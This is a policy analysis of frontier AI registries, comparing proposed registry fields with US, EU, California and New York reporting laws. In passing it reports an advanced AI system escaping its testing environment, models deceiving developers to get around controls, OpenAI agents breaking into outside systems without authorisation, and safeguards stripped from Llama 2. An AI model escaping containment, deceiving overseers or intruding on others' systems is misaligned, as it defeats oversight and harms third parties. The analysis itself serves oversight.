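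A laboratory with no revenue would not have to register, though, however much it spent, because only large frontier developers must register and the bill defines them by both revenue and spending. The spending test has more effect on companies that have begun to sell. About 70,000 customers paying $20 a month would bring in $50 million over three years, so a laboratory could have to register long before it reached New York's threshold of $500 million a year. The bill also tests each company on the first day of every month, whereas New York looks at the previous calendar year. To cover laboratories without sales, Congress could require anyone who meets the spending test to register, regardless of revenue.

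Spending counts whether a company treats it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, which prevents some accounting tricks. But the definition of an affiliate may leave a gap. It covers only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a company's direct subsidiary. New York's definition covers control "directly or indirectly".

The bill would require a Commerce Department official to set its thresholds to cover all the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, but the official could only raise the thresholds. If better methods made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

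### Reporting before training, internal use or release

With a notice before training, officials learn who is building a very large model, even if the developer never sells it. As McKernon and colleagues objected, the notice can't include what the model can do, and the developer's plan may change. In the example, a notice based on the first stage alone would have put the model well below the American threshold.

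A company can test a model by the time it starts using it internally, but internal use can also be risky. The company might use the model to write its security software, carry out AI research or, in an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, trade on the financial markets, all without offering it to a customer. Neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires notice before such use. Both require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so a company could start using a model the day after one summary and not mention it until the next. In the EU, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. A model that only helps a laboratory's own researchers may not meet either condition.

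Defining internal use is also difficult, since testing a model means running it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment the same week the sponsors presented the bill. A duty to report a model before its first use outside testing would have come too late for a system like that.

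A report at release can contain the most information, because the developer has finished its tests and knows who will get access. But it misses whatever happens before launch, and officials may have no time to read it before the model is released. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both let developers publish the report at the same time as the model. Neither counts sharing a model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation as a release.

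A legislature could divide the report among these dates. The developer would file a short notice when it reserved the computers, add test results before it relied on the model internally, and complete the entry before release. The first notice would still have to depend on compute or spending, because little else is known then, but test results could determine how much the developer must report later.

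## What a registry entry should contain and when it is updated

McKernon and colleagues (2024) propose that a registry entry contain eleven kinds of information about a model. Officials could check some of it with a few minutes of arithmetic, but they would have to take other parts on trust unless they sent inspectors. Some kinds of information would also do much more damage than others if they leaked.

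| Field | What officials would use it for | How they could check it | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Contacting the company, or taking it to court | Company records | Little, apart from personal details |
| Open or closed weights | Knowing whether anyone can still withdraw the model | Look for a download | None |
| Parameters, compute and training data | Applying legal thresholds and forecasting | Compare the figures with each other | Rivals learn how the developer balanced size against data |
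| Architecture | Interpreting the other figures | Expert review, though a vague answer is hard to fault | Rivals copy an innovation |
| Hardware | Checking the compute figure | Cloud companies' records | Sabotage, if the entry gives locations |
| Security | Judging whether a thief could take the weights | Inspection | Attackers learn where the defences are weak |
| Evaluations | Choosing which models need attention | Repeat the tests, given access to the model | Criminals learn how to misuse the model |
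| Functions | Deciding which other agencies to involve | Public documentation | Little |
| Monitoring after release | Judging whether the developer would notice misuse | Inspect its records | Criminals learn how to avoid detection |

### Identity and openness

An entry starts with the developer's legal name, address and emergency contacts, then gives the name of each model version, its release date and whether it is still on the market. McKernon and colleagues also list optional items, such as foreign ownership, insurance and major customers. A customer list would help officials judge whom a suspension would hurt, but developers are reluctant to share one.

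The developer must also state whether users can get the model's weights, training data and source code. Once users have the weights, the developer can't recall them, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, as researchers did when they turned Meta's Llama 2 into "BadLlama". This field is among the most important to officials, and it takes almost no effort to complete or check.

### Figures that officials can check against each other

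McKernon and colleagues want developers to report the total number of parameters and the amount of compute to within 10%, and the number of training tokens to within 5%. Developers would also have to report the average number of active parameters, so that officials can estimate the compute used in the first stage of training by multiplying 6 by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens. Its first stage of training would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13), or 1.44 × 10^26, operations. If its developer reported a total of 9 × 10^25, at least one of the figures must be wrong. If it reported 1.8 × 10^26, the other 3.6 × 10^25 operations should be post-training, meaning fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first stage.

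The hardware field provides another check. McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting detailed hardware information, but they want the total capacity of the computers that train and run the model. If Wren 2's computers can carry out 5 × 10^19 operations per second and average 40% of that in practice, 1.8 × 10^26 operations would take about 104 days. Officials would need to compare this with how long training actually lasted, which the 2024 design does not ask for but the developer could add in one line. A dishonest developer could still invent a consistent set of figures, but the entry also names any cloud company that supplied the computers, and officials could ask that company for its records.

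The active parameter count is the least reliable of these figures. The 10% margin applies to the total parameter count, and the average number of active parameters can depend on which inputs the developer uses to measure it. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not studied this measure widely.

For training data, developers would tick categories such as text, labelled images of people, or genetic and biological data. They would not have to name their sources or give the data's copyright status, because data is a trade secret and disclosure could expose them to lawsuits. But the categories are too coarse for applying the design's much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on data from high-risk fields such as biology. Developers would tick the same box for a model with 1% genetic data as for one with 90%, so officials couldn't tell from the entry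 which model the lower threshold applies to. Asking for rough percentages would solve this.

### Fields that depend on the developer's word

The architecture field is meant to let an expert distinguish the model from similar ones without being able to copy it. Developers would give the general type, the number and kinds of layers and any major innovation. McKernon and colleagues rejected a simple menu because designs are too technical and change too quickly. They also admit that officials would find the answers hard to verify, which gives developers a reason to be vague. This problem is less serious because officials need the architecture mainly to interpret the other figures. For example, it would explain why a model with three trillion parameters uses only 400 billion at a time.

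The evaluation field is more valuable but has a larger gap, because the design requires no particular test. Developers must report the tests they ran, including their methods, scores and, where possible, results for each question, and summarise red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. But a developer that ran no tests could leave the field almost empty and still file a complete entry. Two developers may also report the same score on tests of very different difficulty. Officials could repeat the tests only if the developer or another law gave them access to the model.

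The security and monitoring sections of an entry describe the developer's practices. McKernon and colleagues want the security description to follow a standard framework, such as RAND's security levels for model weights, which would at least make entries comparable. For monitoring, the developer would report the warning signs it tracks, the level at which it acts and when it would alert the government. This would help officials judge what an absence of reports means, since it is much less reassuring if the developer investigates only after a hundred suspicious requests a day than if it investigates after one.

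### What New York and the European Union ask for

New York's filing is much shorter and describes the company instead of the model. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a large frontier developer to give its business names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50%. A foreign government's investment fund with a 30% stake would therefore appear in a privately held developer's filing but not in a publicly traded developer's.

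None of the required fields identifies a model, its size or its abilities. The state may be able to change this without a new law, because the filing must contain "all the information required by the office" that runs the scheme. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator, which houses the office, can also make rules "as needed". It is untested whether this authority allows the state to demand technical details.

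In New York, developers describe the model itself in a separate report on their websites. According to a summary by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the report must cover the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The list does not include parameters, training data or the amount of compute, so officials in New York could not do the arithmetic above from either document.

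The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires is closer to the 2024 design. For general-purpose models, it includes "the architecture and number of parameters", which developers must also give to businesses that build on the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must explain how the system's software components fit together. For AI systems in high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, the Act requires a description of where the training data came from and how the developer obtained, labelled and cleaned it, which is more than McKernon and colleagues would ask for. But they point out that the Act leaves unclear how detailed a description of architecture must be.

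### Model families and what counts as a new model

Developers usually build families of related models. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 at least fifty models went by that name. Requiring a full entry for each model would overwhelm the registry, but a single entry for the whole family would hide important differences.

McKernon and colleagues propose letting AI developers register related versions of a model as a family, an idea taken from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company register several strengths of a medicine together if they have the same active ingredient, but a different way of delivering the drug can require a separate registration. For each model family, the developer would fully describe only the most capable version on each measure. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous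 best by about 20% in parameters, compute, training data or a test of dangerous abilities. Otherwise, the developer would report only the version's name.

This works well for a larger model trained from scratch, but post-training often changes a model's behaviour greatly with little compute. It turned GPT-3, a program that continued a piece of text, into ChatGPT. Wren 2's developer could run another round of reinforcement learning on the model, nearly as long as the original post-training, and add less than 20% to its total compute. Many developers now improve their models continuously, so there may be no single day on which the old model becomes a new one.

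If the registry compares each version with the one before, five rounds that each add 15% would double the total compute without triggering a full entry. Measuring the change from the last full entry would prevent this. The 20% rule is also ambiguous for test scores. A rise from 5% to 6% is a 20% increase but may be noise, while a rise from 70% to 83% is slightly less than 20% and could be far more worrying.

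To discourage developers from putting everything in one family, McKernon and colleagues would require all its members to have the same security and the same open or closed status. If one version later crossed the threshold for a stricter rule, that rule would apply to the whole family. This second deterrent would be weak at first, since a registry without mandatory standards has few strict rules to extend. The age limit is firmer, because a version released more than two years after the original registration must start a new family. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a full entry for versions released after three years, but the two-year rule seems to make that unnecessary.

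### How often to update an entry

Under the 2024 design, developers would confirm or correct every entry twice a year, even if they had released nothing. McKernon and colleagues considered annual updates too slow for AI. A US proposal called for quarterly reports that also covered plans for the next six months, but McKernon and colleagues thought this would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more about safety.

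In New York, a developer must renew its filing every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. A two-year interval would be far too long for technical details, but it is reasonable for addresses and shareholders. Because the filing need not describe the model, even a large improvement in the model's abilities does not require a renewal.

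A developer must publish a new public report on a model when it releases a "substantially modified" version. New York has each large developer explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Developers can therefore update the definition as training methods change, but if two companies make the same change, only one of them might have to report it.

The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use can arrive even later. Under current guidance, developers have 30 days after the end of each quarter to file them, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a company begins using a model on 1 January, officials may not read about it until 30 April.

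### What to publish and what to keep secret

McKernon and colleagues would keep the entry confidential and disclose only that the developer has registered the model. New York publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details, and requires the reports on models to be public. A developer may redact those reports to protect trade secrets or security, but where it safely can, it must describe what it removed and why.

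A registry could publish the parts of an entry that reveal little and restrict the rest, as the EU does for chemicals. Keeping release dates and intended uses secret would achieve nothing if developers already have to post them online. Compute and parameter counts are commercially sensitive but would be of limited use to a criminal. Descriptions of security weaknesses and successful attacks on a model's safeguards need much stronger protection.

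Collecting these details in one place creates a new risk. Today, a spy looking for the AI company that is easiest to steal from has to investigate each one. With access to the registry, the spy could quickly compare their defences. Governments have lost sensitive records before. In 2015, hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, a case that McKernon and colleagues also cite.

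One remedy is to leave the most dangerous details with the developer. New York does something similar with redacted reports, requiring the developer to keep the full text for five years. A registry could hold a summary and a digital fingerprint of the full document, so that officials could check later that nobody had altered it. In an emergency, however, officials would have to get the document from the company.

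Sharing entries between governments makes the trade-off harder. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. Developers would then not have to explain the same risk repeatedly, but each additional official with access is another person an attacker could trick.

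### An entry and four changes

Suppose that a company called Ostler releases Wren 2 on 1 March 2027, and that the registry follows the 2024 design but makes more of the entry public. A short version might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ostler, with a phone number that staff answer day and night | Name public, number confidential |
| Version | Wren 2.0, on the market since 1 March | Public |
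| Openness | Weights, data and source code all closed | Public |
| Parameters | 3 trillion in total, 400 billion active | Confidential |
| Compute | 1.8 × 10^26 operations | Confidential |
| Data | 60 trillion tokens of text and images, with 1% genetic data | Confidential |
| Architecture | Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token | Confidential |
| Hardware | Rented from a named cloud company; 5 × 10^19 operations per second | Confidential |
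| Security | RAND Security Level 3 for the weights | Confidential |
| Evaluations | 40% on a test of solving problems in virus experiments | Short summary public, full results confidential |
| Functions | Answers questions and writes code | Public |
| Monitoring | Staff review any account with three suspicious biology requests | Confidential |

In April, Ostler fine-tunes the model to help biologists plan experiments. This adds 2 × 10^24 operations, about 1% of the original compute, so under the 20% rule the company would normally report only the new version's name, Wren 2.1. In New York, it would have to publish a new report only if its own framework treats the change as substantial. The name would be enough if the fine-tuning were for writing poetry, but compute is a poor guide here because the new training is in the area where the model is most dangerous. Ostler should repeat the virus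 test and update the entry with the result before it releases the new version.

In June, Ostler connects Wren 2.1 to a service that orders laboratory supplies, including synthetic DNA. The weights are the same, so this is not a new model in the usual sense, and under the 2024 design Ostler could wait until the next update in September to report the change. It is also unclear whether New York would count it as a modification of the model. Yet a model that could only give advice can now obtain materials. The registry should require notice before a developer connects a model to tools that can buy hazardous materials, move large sums of money or control important equipment. Developers can report connections to lower-risk tools, such as a calendar, in the regular update.

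In July, an outside researcher finds a better way to prompt Wren 2.1, and its score on the virus test rises to 62%, from 41% after the fine-tuning. Ostler has changed nothing, but the entry now badly understates the danger. The 20% rule in the 2024 design applies to new versions, so a new result for an old version would not trigger a full entry. The rules should require a fast update in this case, perhaps a short notice within three days and full results within two weeks, because the same method might work on other companies' models. As Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, this duty might discourage testing. Covering results that a developer learns from outsiders would help, since Ostler could not avoid the duty by running fewer tests of its own.

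In August, a thief copies the weights. Ostler should phone the registry within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know who did it, and update the entry as the investigation continues. A January 2026 article in the National Law Review, written before the legislature amended New York's law, listed theft of weights among the incidents developers had to report. Under the final text, as IRMI and Davis Wright Tremaine explain, the theft itself counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Ostler may therefore not have to report it as one before anyone is hurt, which is when a warning would be most useful.

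After the theft, the entry would matter more than it did on the day of release. Officials would need to know which version the thief took, because Wren 2.1 has training in biology that Wren 2.0 lacks. They could look up that version's latest test results without waiting for Ostler's engineers, and check which other developers rely on the same security measures. They should also read the openness field differently, because Ostler can no longer withdraw every copy of Wren 2.1, even though the model is still officially closed.

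## Reporting duties that governments have put into law

The US federal government, the European Union, California and New York have all required frontier developers to report to officials, though none has set up a registry as detailed as the 2024 design. The US federal requirement came first and lasted less than fifteen months.

### The federal duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, their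 protections against theft and tampering, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if they had no model of their own.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Under the U.S. Code, the President may demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer the Act, and may gather information to study whether American industry can support the national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing frontier AI models or planning to.

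In September 2024 the department proposed to turn this survey into a standing duty. It would have applied to any American company that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. According to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company would email the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that runs export controls, and would have 30 days to answer the questionnaire it got back. It would then report any changes every quarter.

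Under the proposed rule, a company that stopped this work would have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that it had nothing to add. For example, a company that trained its last large model in early 2025 would have to file until the end of 2026. These reports would be tedious for the company, but they would help officials tell a developer with nothing to report from one that was ignoring the rule.

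The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the criteria. The low end is probably zero because few or no existing models had reached the threshold. With so few companies, officials could call each one that missed a deadline, which partly addresses Guha and colleagues' concern about the volume of filings.

The legal basis was more doubtful. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that parts of the order exceeded the Defense Production Act because earlier presidents had used the Act for physical supply chains and production crises. In its notice of the rule, the department answered this kind of objection by saying that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply reliable models. It also asked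 for test results on biological weapons because, it said, the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use the models.

That last argument is the weakest, because it would justify collecting information about almost anything an enemy might use. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security also called the reports vital for "ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the rule contained no such standards. A company challenging the rule could have quoted this to show that the bureau was regulating AI safety under a law about industrial supply. The single survey was easier to defend, since the Act explicitly allows industry studies.

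No court had to decide the question, because the quarterly reports never began. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024, in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

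According to Wilson Sonsini, the department's survey collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers. The Defense Production Act keeps such responses confidential, and the department has not published the companies' names or what they reported. The episode shows that the government could find the leading developers and make them reply within a few months, but not whether the replies were accurate or whether any official used them. A later president could repeat the survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

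### The European Union's two-week notice

The European duty is harder to remove because it is part of the AI Act, which only the EU's legislature can change. It has applied since August 2025. The notice, due within two weeks, must show that the model has passed 10^25 operations or will pass it.

A developer that disputes the presumption of systemic risk might argue, for example, that a wasteful training run produced a model well behind the leading ones. It must support the claim with evidence, and if the Commission finds that evidence insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. While the Commission decides, the developer must still meet the extra obligations, which include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

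The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, data, test results and number of users, among other things. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision. The power to designate lets the Commission bring a model under the rules even if its developer never filed a notice, which isn't possible under a registry that depends on developers' filings.

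This duty is a form of notification, because a developer that has sent its notice can put the model on the market the same day without waiting for approval. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to intervene after release by demanding documents, testing a model itself, requiring a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restricting or withdrawing the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

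The power to withdraw a model makes the European regime resemble negative licensing, though the Commission must first find a reason to use it.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no date for the first list, and the Commission does not appear to have published one. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which developers have notified the Commission, whether any did so late, or how often it has accepted an argument that a model poses no systemic risk.

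### California's reports without a register

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It does not require developers to register, so officials have no complete list of the companies it covers. Developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires. New York copied most of the law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and public reports on models, but they differ in several other ways:

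| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Filing about the company | None | Required of large frontier developers |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office accepts |
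| Maximum penalty the attorney general can seek | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act |

The summaries are the closest California comes to a register, because officials learn from them about models that nobody outside the company has used. They contain only the developer's own assessment. A developer can choose to report twice a year instead of quarterly if that schedule is reasonable, while in New York the office would have to agree to the change.

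Both states also require companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Suppose Ostler's framework promises an outside review before the company releases any model that scores above 50% on its virus test. Neither state prescribes the test, the score or the review. But if Ostler skipped the review and released a model that scored 60%, the attorney general could seek a penalty because the company broke its own rule. Ostler could avoid this by first removing the promise from its framework. It would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but by then the model might already be on sale. The duty therefore does more to stop companies from quietly ignoring their promises than to stop them from weakening them.

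Little public evidence yet shows how California's law works. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. Outsiders would find it hard to identify a company that never filed, and the office might too.

### New York's filing duty

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to revise it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Among other changes, the revision cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. It also created an office to run the scheme, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

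New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers must set up an account, confirm that the person filing is authorized to act for the company, and submit a disclosure statement by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. These developers are covered if their models operate in New York, even if they are headquartered in another state.

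The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of noticing it, but defines such incidents narrowly. They usually involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers must report this deception even if nobody is hurt.

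Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones. A laboratory with a dangerous model and little revenue must therefore report incidents, but faces no stated fine if it fails to do so.

### Whether the New York filing is a licence

Read alone, New York's filing duty sounds like a licensing requirement, such as the one for running a nuclear plant. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the scheme's costs.

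The rest of the section describes registration. A developer must file its statement, but nothing in the Act requires the office to approve it, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Act gives officials no power to refuse a statement because they think a model is dangerous, or to suspend or cancel a statement. If they believe a developer has broken the duty, they must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing a penalty, so the developer doesn't have to prove in advance that it deserves to operate.

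The filing also covers the company rather than individual models. A developer that files in January 2027 could train and release five new models by the end of 2028 under the same statement, although it would have to publish a report on each. A licensing authority that wanted to control models would be unlikely to let one approval cover models that did not yet exist.

Three features could still make the duty more burdensome than a simple register. One is that payment is a condition of operating, so a developer that files a perfect statement but doesn't pay its bill would be breaking the law. The Act does not cover what happens if the office sends the bill late. Presumably a developer would not be in breach for failing to pay a share that nobody has calculated, but the office could settle this by rule.

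The word "current" causes a second problem. A developer must renew its statement whenever the information changes materially, and the Act allows no grace period. A private company's statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of its shares, so it would be out of date as soon as a new investor acquired 6%. On a literal reading, the company could not lawfully run its models until it filed again. The office is unlikely to enforce the law this way, but a rule allowing 30 days for updates would remove the doubt.

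The most important feature is the office's power to add questions to the statement. Questions about models and tests would only make the filing longer, but if the office treated a statement as incomplete until the model passed a test, it would create a licence. The Act doesn't appear to allow this, because the office's power to ask for more covers "reporting or publication requirements", which don't include a requirement to pass a test.

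### What the office can do with an incomplete statement

The Act doesn't set out a procedure for incomplete statements. It doesn't let the office return one and pause the time limit, and it doesn't provide that a statement counts as filed on the day it arrives. Suppose Ostler files on 20 December and leaves out an investor who sold a 7% stake three years earlier. DIGIT would probably first ask the company's contact person for the missing name. If Ostler refused, the office could argue that the company had not filed "as required", hold a hearing and impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day until it did.

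The office could not order Ostler to switch off its model, but a court might be able to. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, and the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place. The attorney general could argue that Ostler broke the law again each day it operated without a valid statement. No court has tested this argument, and a judge might well think that shutting down a widely used model was an excessive response to the omission of one shareholder's name. Even if the attorney general won, Ostler could end the dispute by supplying the name, which would not be enough under a licensing law.

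Leaving a company off the public list of developers that have filed would put more informal pressure on it. If banks and hospitals began to check the list before buying, a developer with an incomplete statement could lose sales without any hearing. The Act doesn't require customers to check. But the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's text covers "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a phrase the Act never defines, without a current disclosure. A bank that runs a developer's model on its own computers might worry that the clause covers it too. The clause was probably meant to cover only developers, and the office should confirm this.

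### The cost of filing and of failing to file

New York makes the companies pay for their own supervision. Its budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on the September announcement. If the state recovered the full amount equally from ten developers, each would pay a little over $1 million.

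The Act requires "pro rata shares" but does not specify what they should be proportional to. If only two companies filed, one with annual revenue of $1 billion and the other with $49 billion, equal shares would cost each of them $5.2 million. If the department divided the total in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would pay $208,000 and the larger nearly $10.2 million. Revenue-based shares would be fairer to companies just above the $500 million threshold.

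The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. If this were the only consequence, staying off the register could be cheaper than joining it. The Act partly prevents this by letting the office also collect an amount equal to the unpaid share, so a company can't save the fee by not registering.

The attorney general may be able to seek larger penalties. The penalties of $1 million and $3 million apply when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document, and a disclosure statement sent to an office is arguably transmitted. But the Act calls these statements "filed" and sets a separate penalty for them, so a developer could argue that the larger penalties apply only to other reports. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to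 register.

### The people who will read the filings

DIGIT made its first full-time appointment in September 2026. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, Marc Gilman became deputy director for the RAISE Act, and more staff were to join in the following months. Gilman had been general counsel of a company that sells compliance software. Staff at the financial regulator, including cybersecurity and AI specialists, were already working on the scheme.

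The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could help because an office of lawyers and administrators may not be able to judge the quality of a safety test. But the Act only lists the subjects a framework must cover, so if the centre found that a framework covered them all but was weak, DIGIT could do little more than criticise it.

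In November, New York Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that her office has encouraged employees of AI companies to submit complaints. Officials may need such tips to discover that a summary left something out, but the Act itself does not protect employees who provide them.

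Hochul is considering additions to the law, including a requirement for "kill switches" to isolate or shut down an advanced model that got out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). If officials could order a company to use one, New York would have the power over models that its filing duty does not provide.

### The federal challenge to state reporting laws

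The states' laws face pressure from the federal government. An executive order of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The list had to include laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose or report information, since the amendment protects free speech and, in some cases, the right not to speak. The order also provided for a task force to which the Secretary would refer some of these laws.

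A challenge on these grounds would be weakest against New York's register. Company names, addresses and shareholders are routine facts, and businesses already report similar details to many agencies. The requirement to publish frameworks is more vulnerable because a developer must explain how it judges catastrophic risk, and it may regard that judgment as a disputed opinion. Even if a court struck down that part of the Act, the Act's severability clause would leave the filing duty in place.

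If Congress passes incident reporting requirements at least as strict as New York's, the Act also allows DIGIT to let developers follow the federal law and send the state a copy of their report. Developers would then not have to prepare two reports on the same event, but they would still have to file the disclosure statement.

### When evidence will appear

At the end of November 2026, New York's deadline was still a month away, so no company could have missed it. The public list should provide the first evidence of compliance in early 2027. Outsiders will be able to compare it with the companies they already know to be training the largest models, and would easily notice if a well-known company were missing. A less familiar company could be missing because it broke the law, or because its revenue or training compute was too low for the requirement to apply.

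The list won't show whether anybody reads what the companies send. DIGIT must publish an annual report from January 2028, but the Act requires only anonymised information on incidents, other relevant findings on safety and any suggested changes to the law. The office doesn't have to describe in the report how it used the quarterly summaries, how many statements arrived late or what it did about them.

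## What a government gains from visibility alone

If a registry can't refuse anyone, its value depends on what officials learn from it and what they then do. The case for such a registry rests on four claims:

1. Developers know things about their models that governments don't.
2. Officials would make better decisions if they knew them too.
3. A filing duty would deliver this information truthfully and in time.
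4. The government could act on it with the powers it already has.

There is good evidence that governments lack useful information, but it is much less certain that filings would arrive in time or that officials could act on them. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' computer systems without the company's knowledge.

### What developers know and governments don't

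In 2021, governments could still learn a lot about AI from public sources. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) urged them to track research papers, test results and products on the market instead of calling in experts after each surprise. Under their proposal, officials would see only what an ordinary customer could, apart from some information shared confidentially about security threats.

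Two years later, in 2023, Jess Whittlestone wanted governments to see much more. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's compute and design details, citing competition and safety. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, suggested that leading developers voluntarily send the British government "training run reports" before and during training, and again before and after release. Each report would describe the developer's tests and results, the amount of compute, and the type and location of the chips. Ideally, officials would get a month's notice of both training and release.

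Three developers had just promised the UK early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought the reports were still necessary because officials lacked the expertise to run some of the tests themselves. Officials also couldn't determine a model's training compute from using it, or try out a model that didn't exist yet.

Hadfield also compares AI with other industries. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, and a patent has to explain how an invention works. A regulator who uses an AI model through an API can't take it apart, and can't easily tell whether the company has changed it since the last test.

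All this makes a strong case that governments know too little, but it also assumes that developers know what their own models are doing.

### What officials could do with the information

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats visibility as one of three building blocks of regulation, alongside safety standards and ways to make developers follow them. It warns that ill-informed regulators may pick the wrong targets or choose rules that don't work. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a summary of a workshop at the Georgetown University research centre, calls visibility a "promising and shovel-ready place to start" and considers requirements for security and risk management less ready. Neither paper claims that visibility is enough. Officials who can't refuse a model could still use the information in at least six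 ways.

Visibility can help a government prepare defences. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of a government that notices a surge in research on AI hacking and spends more on cyberdefence. A developer can give a more specific warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company told the software firm JFrog in July about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and distributing software packages. JFrog could then protect its other customers. A cybersecurity agency with the same information could have warned the hospitals and banks that use the program.

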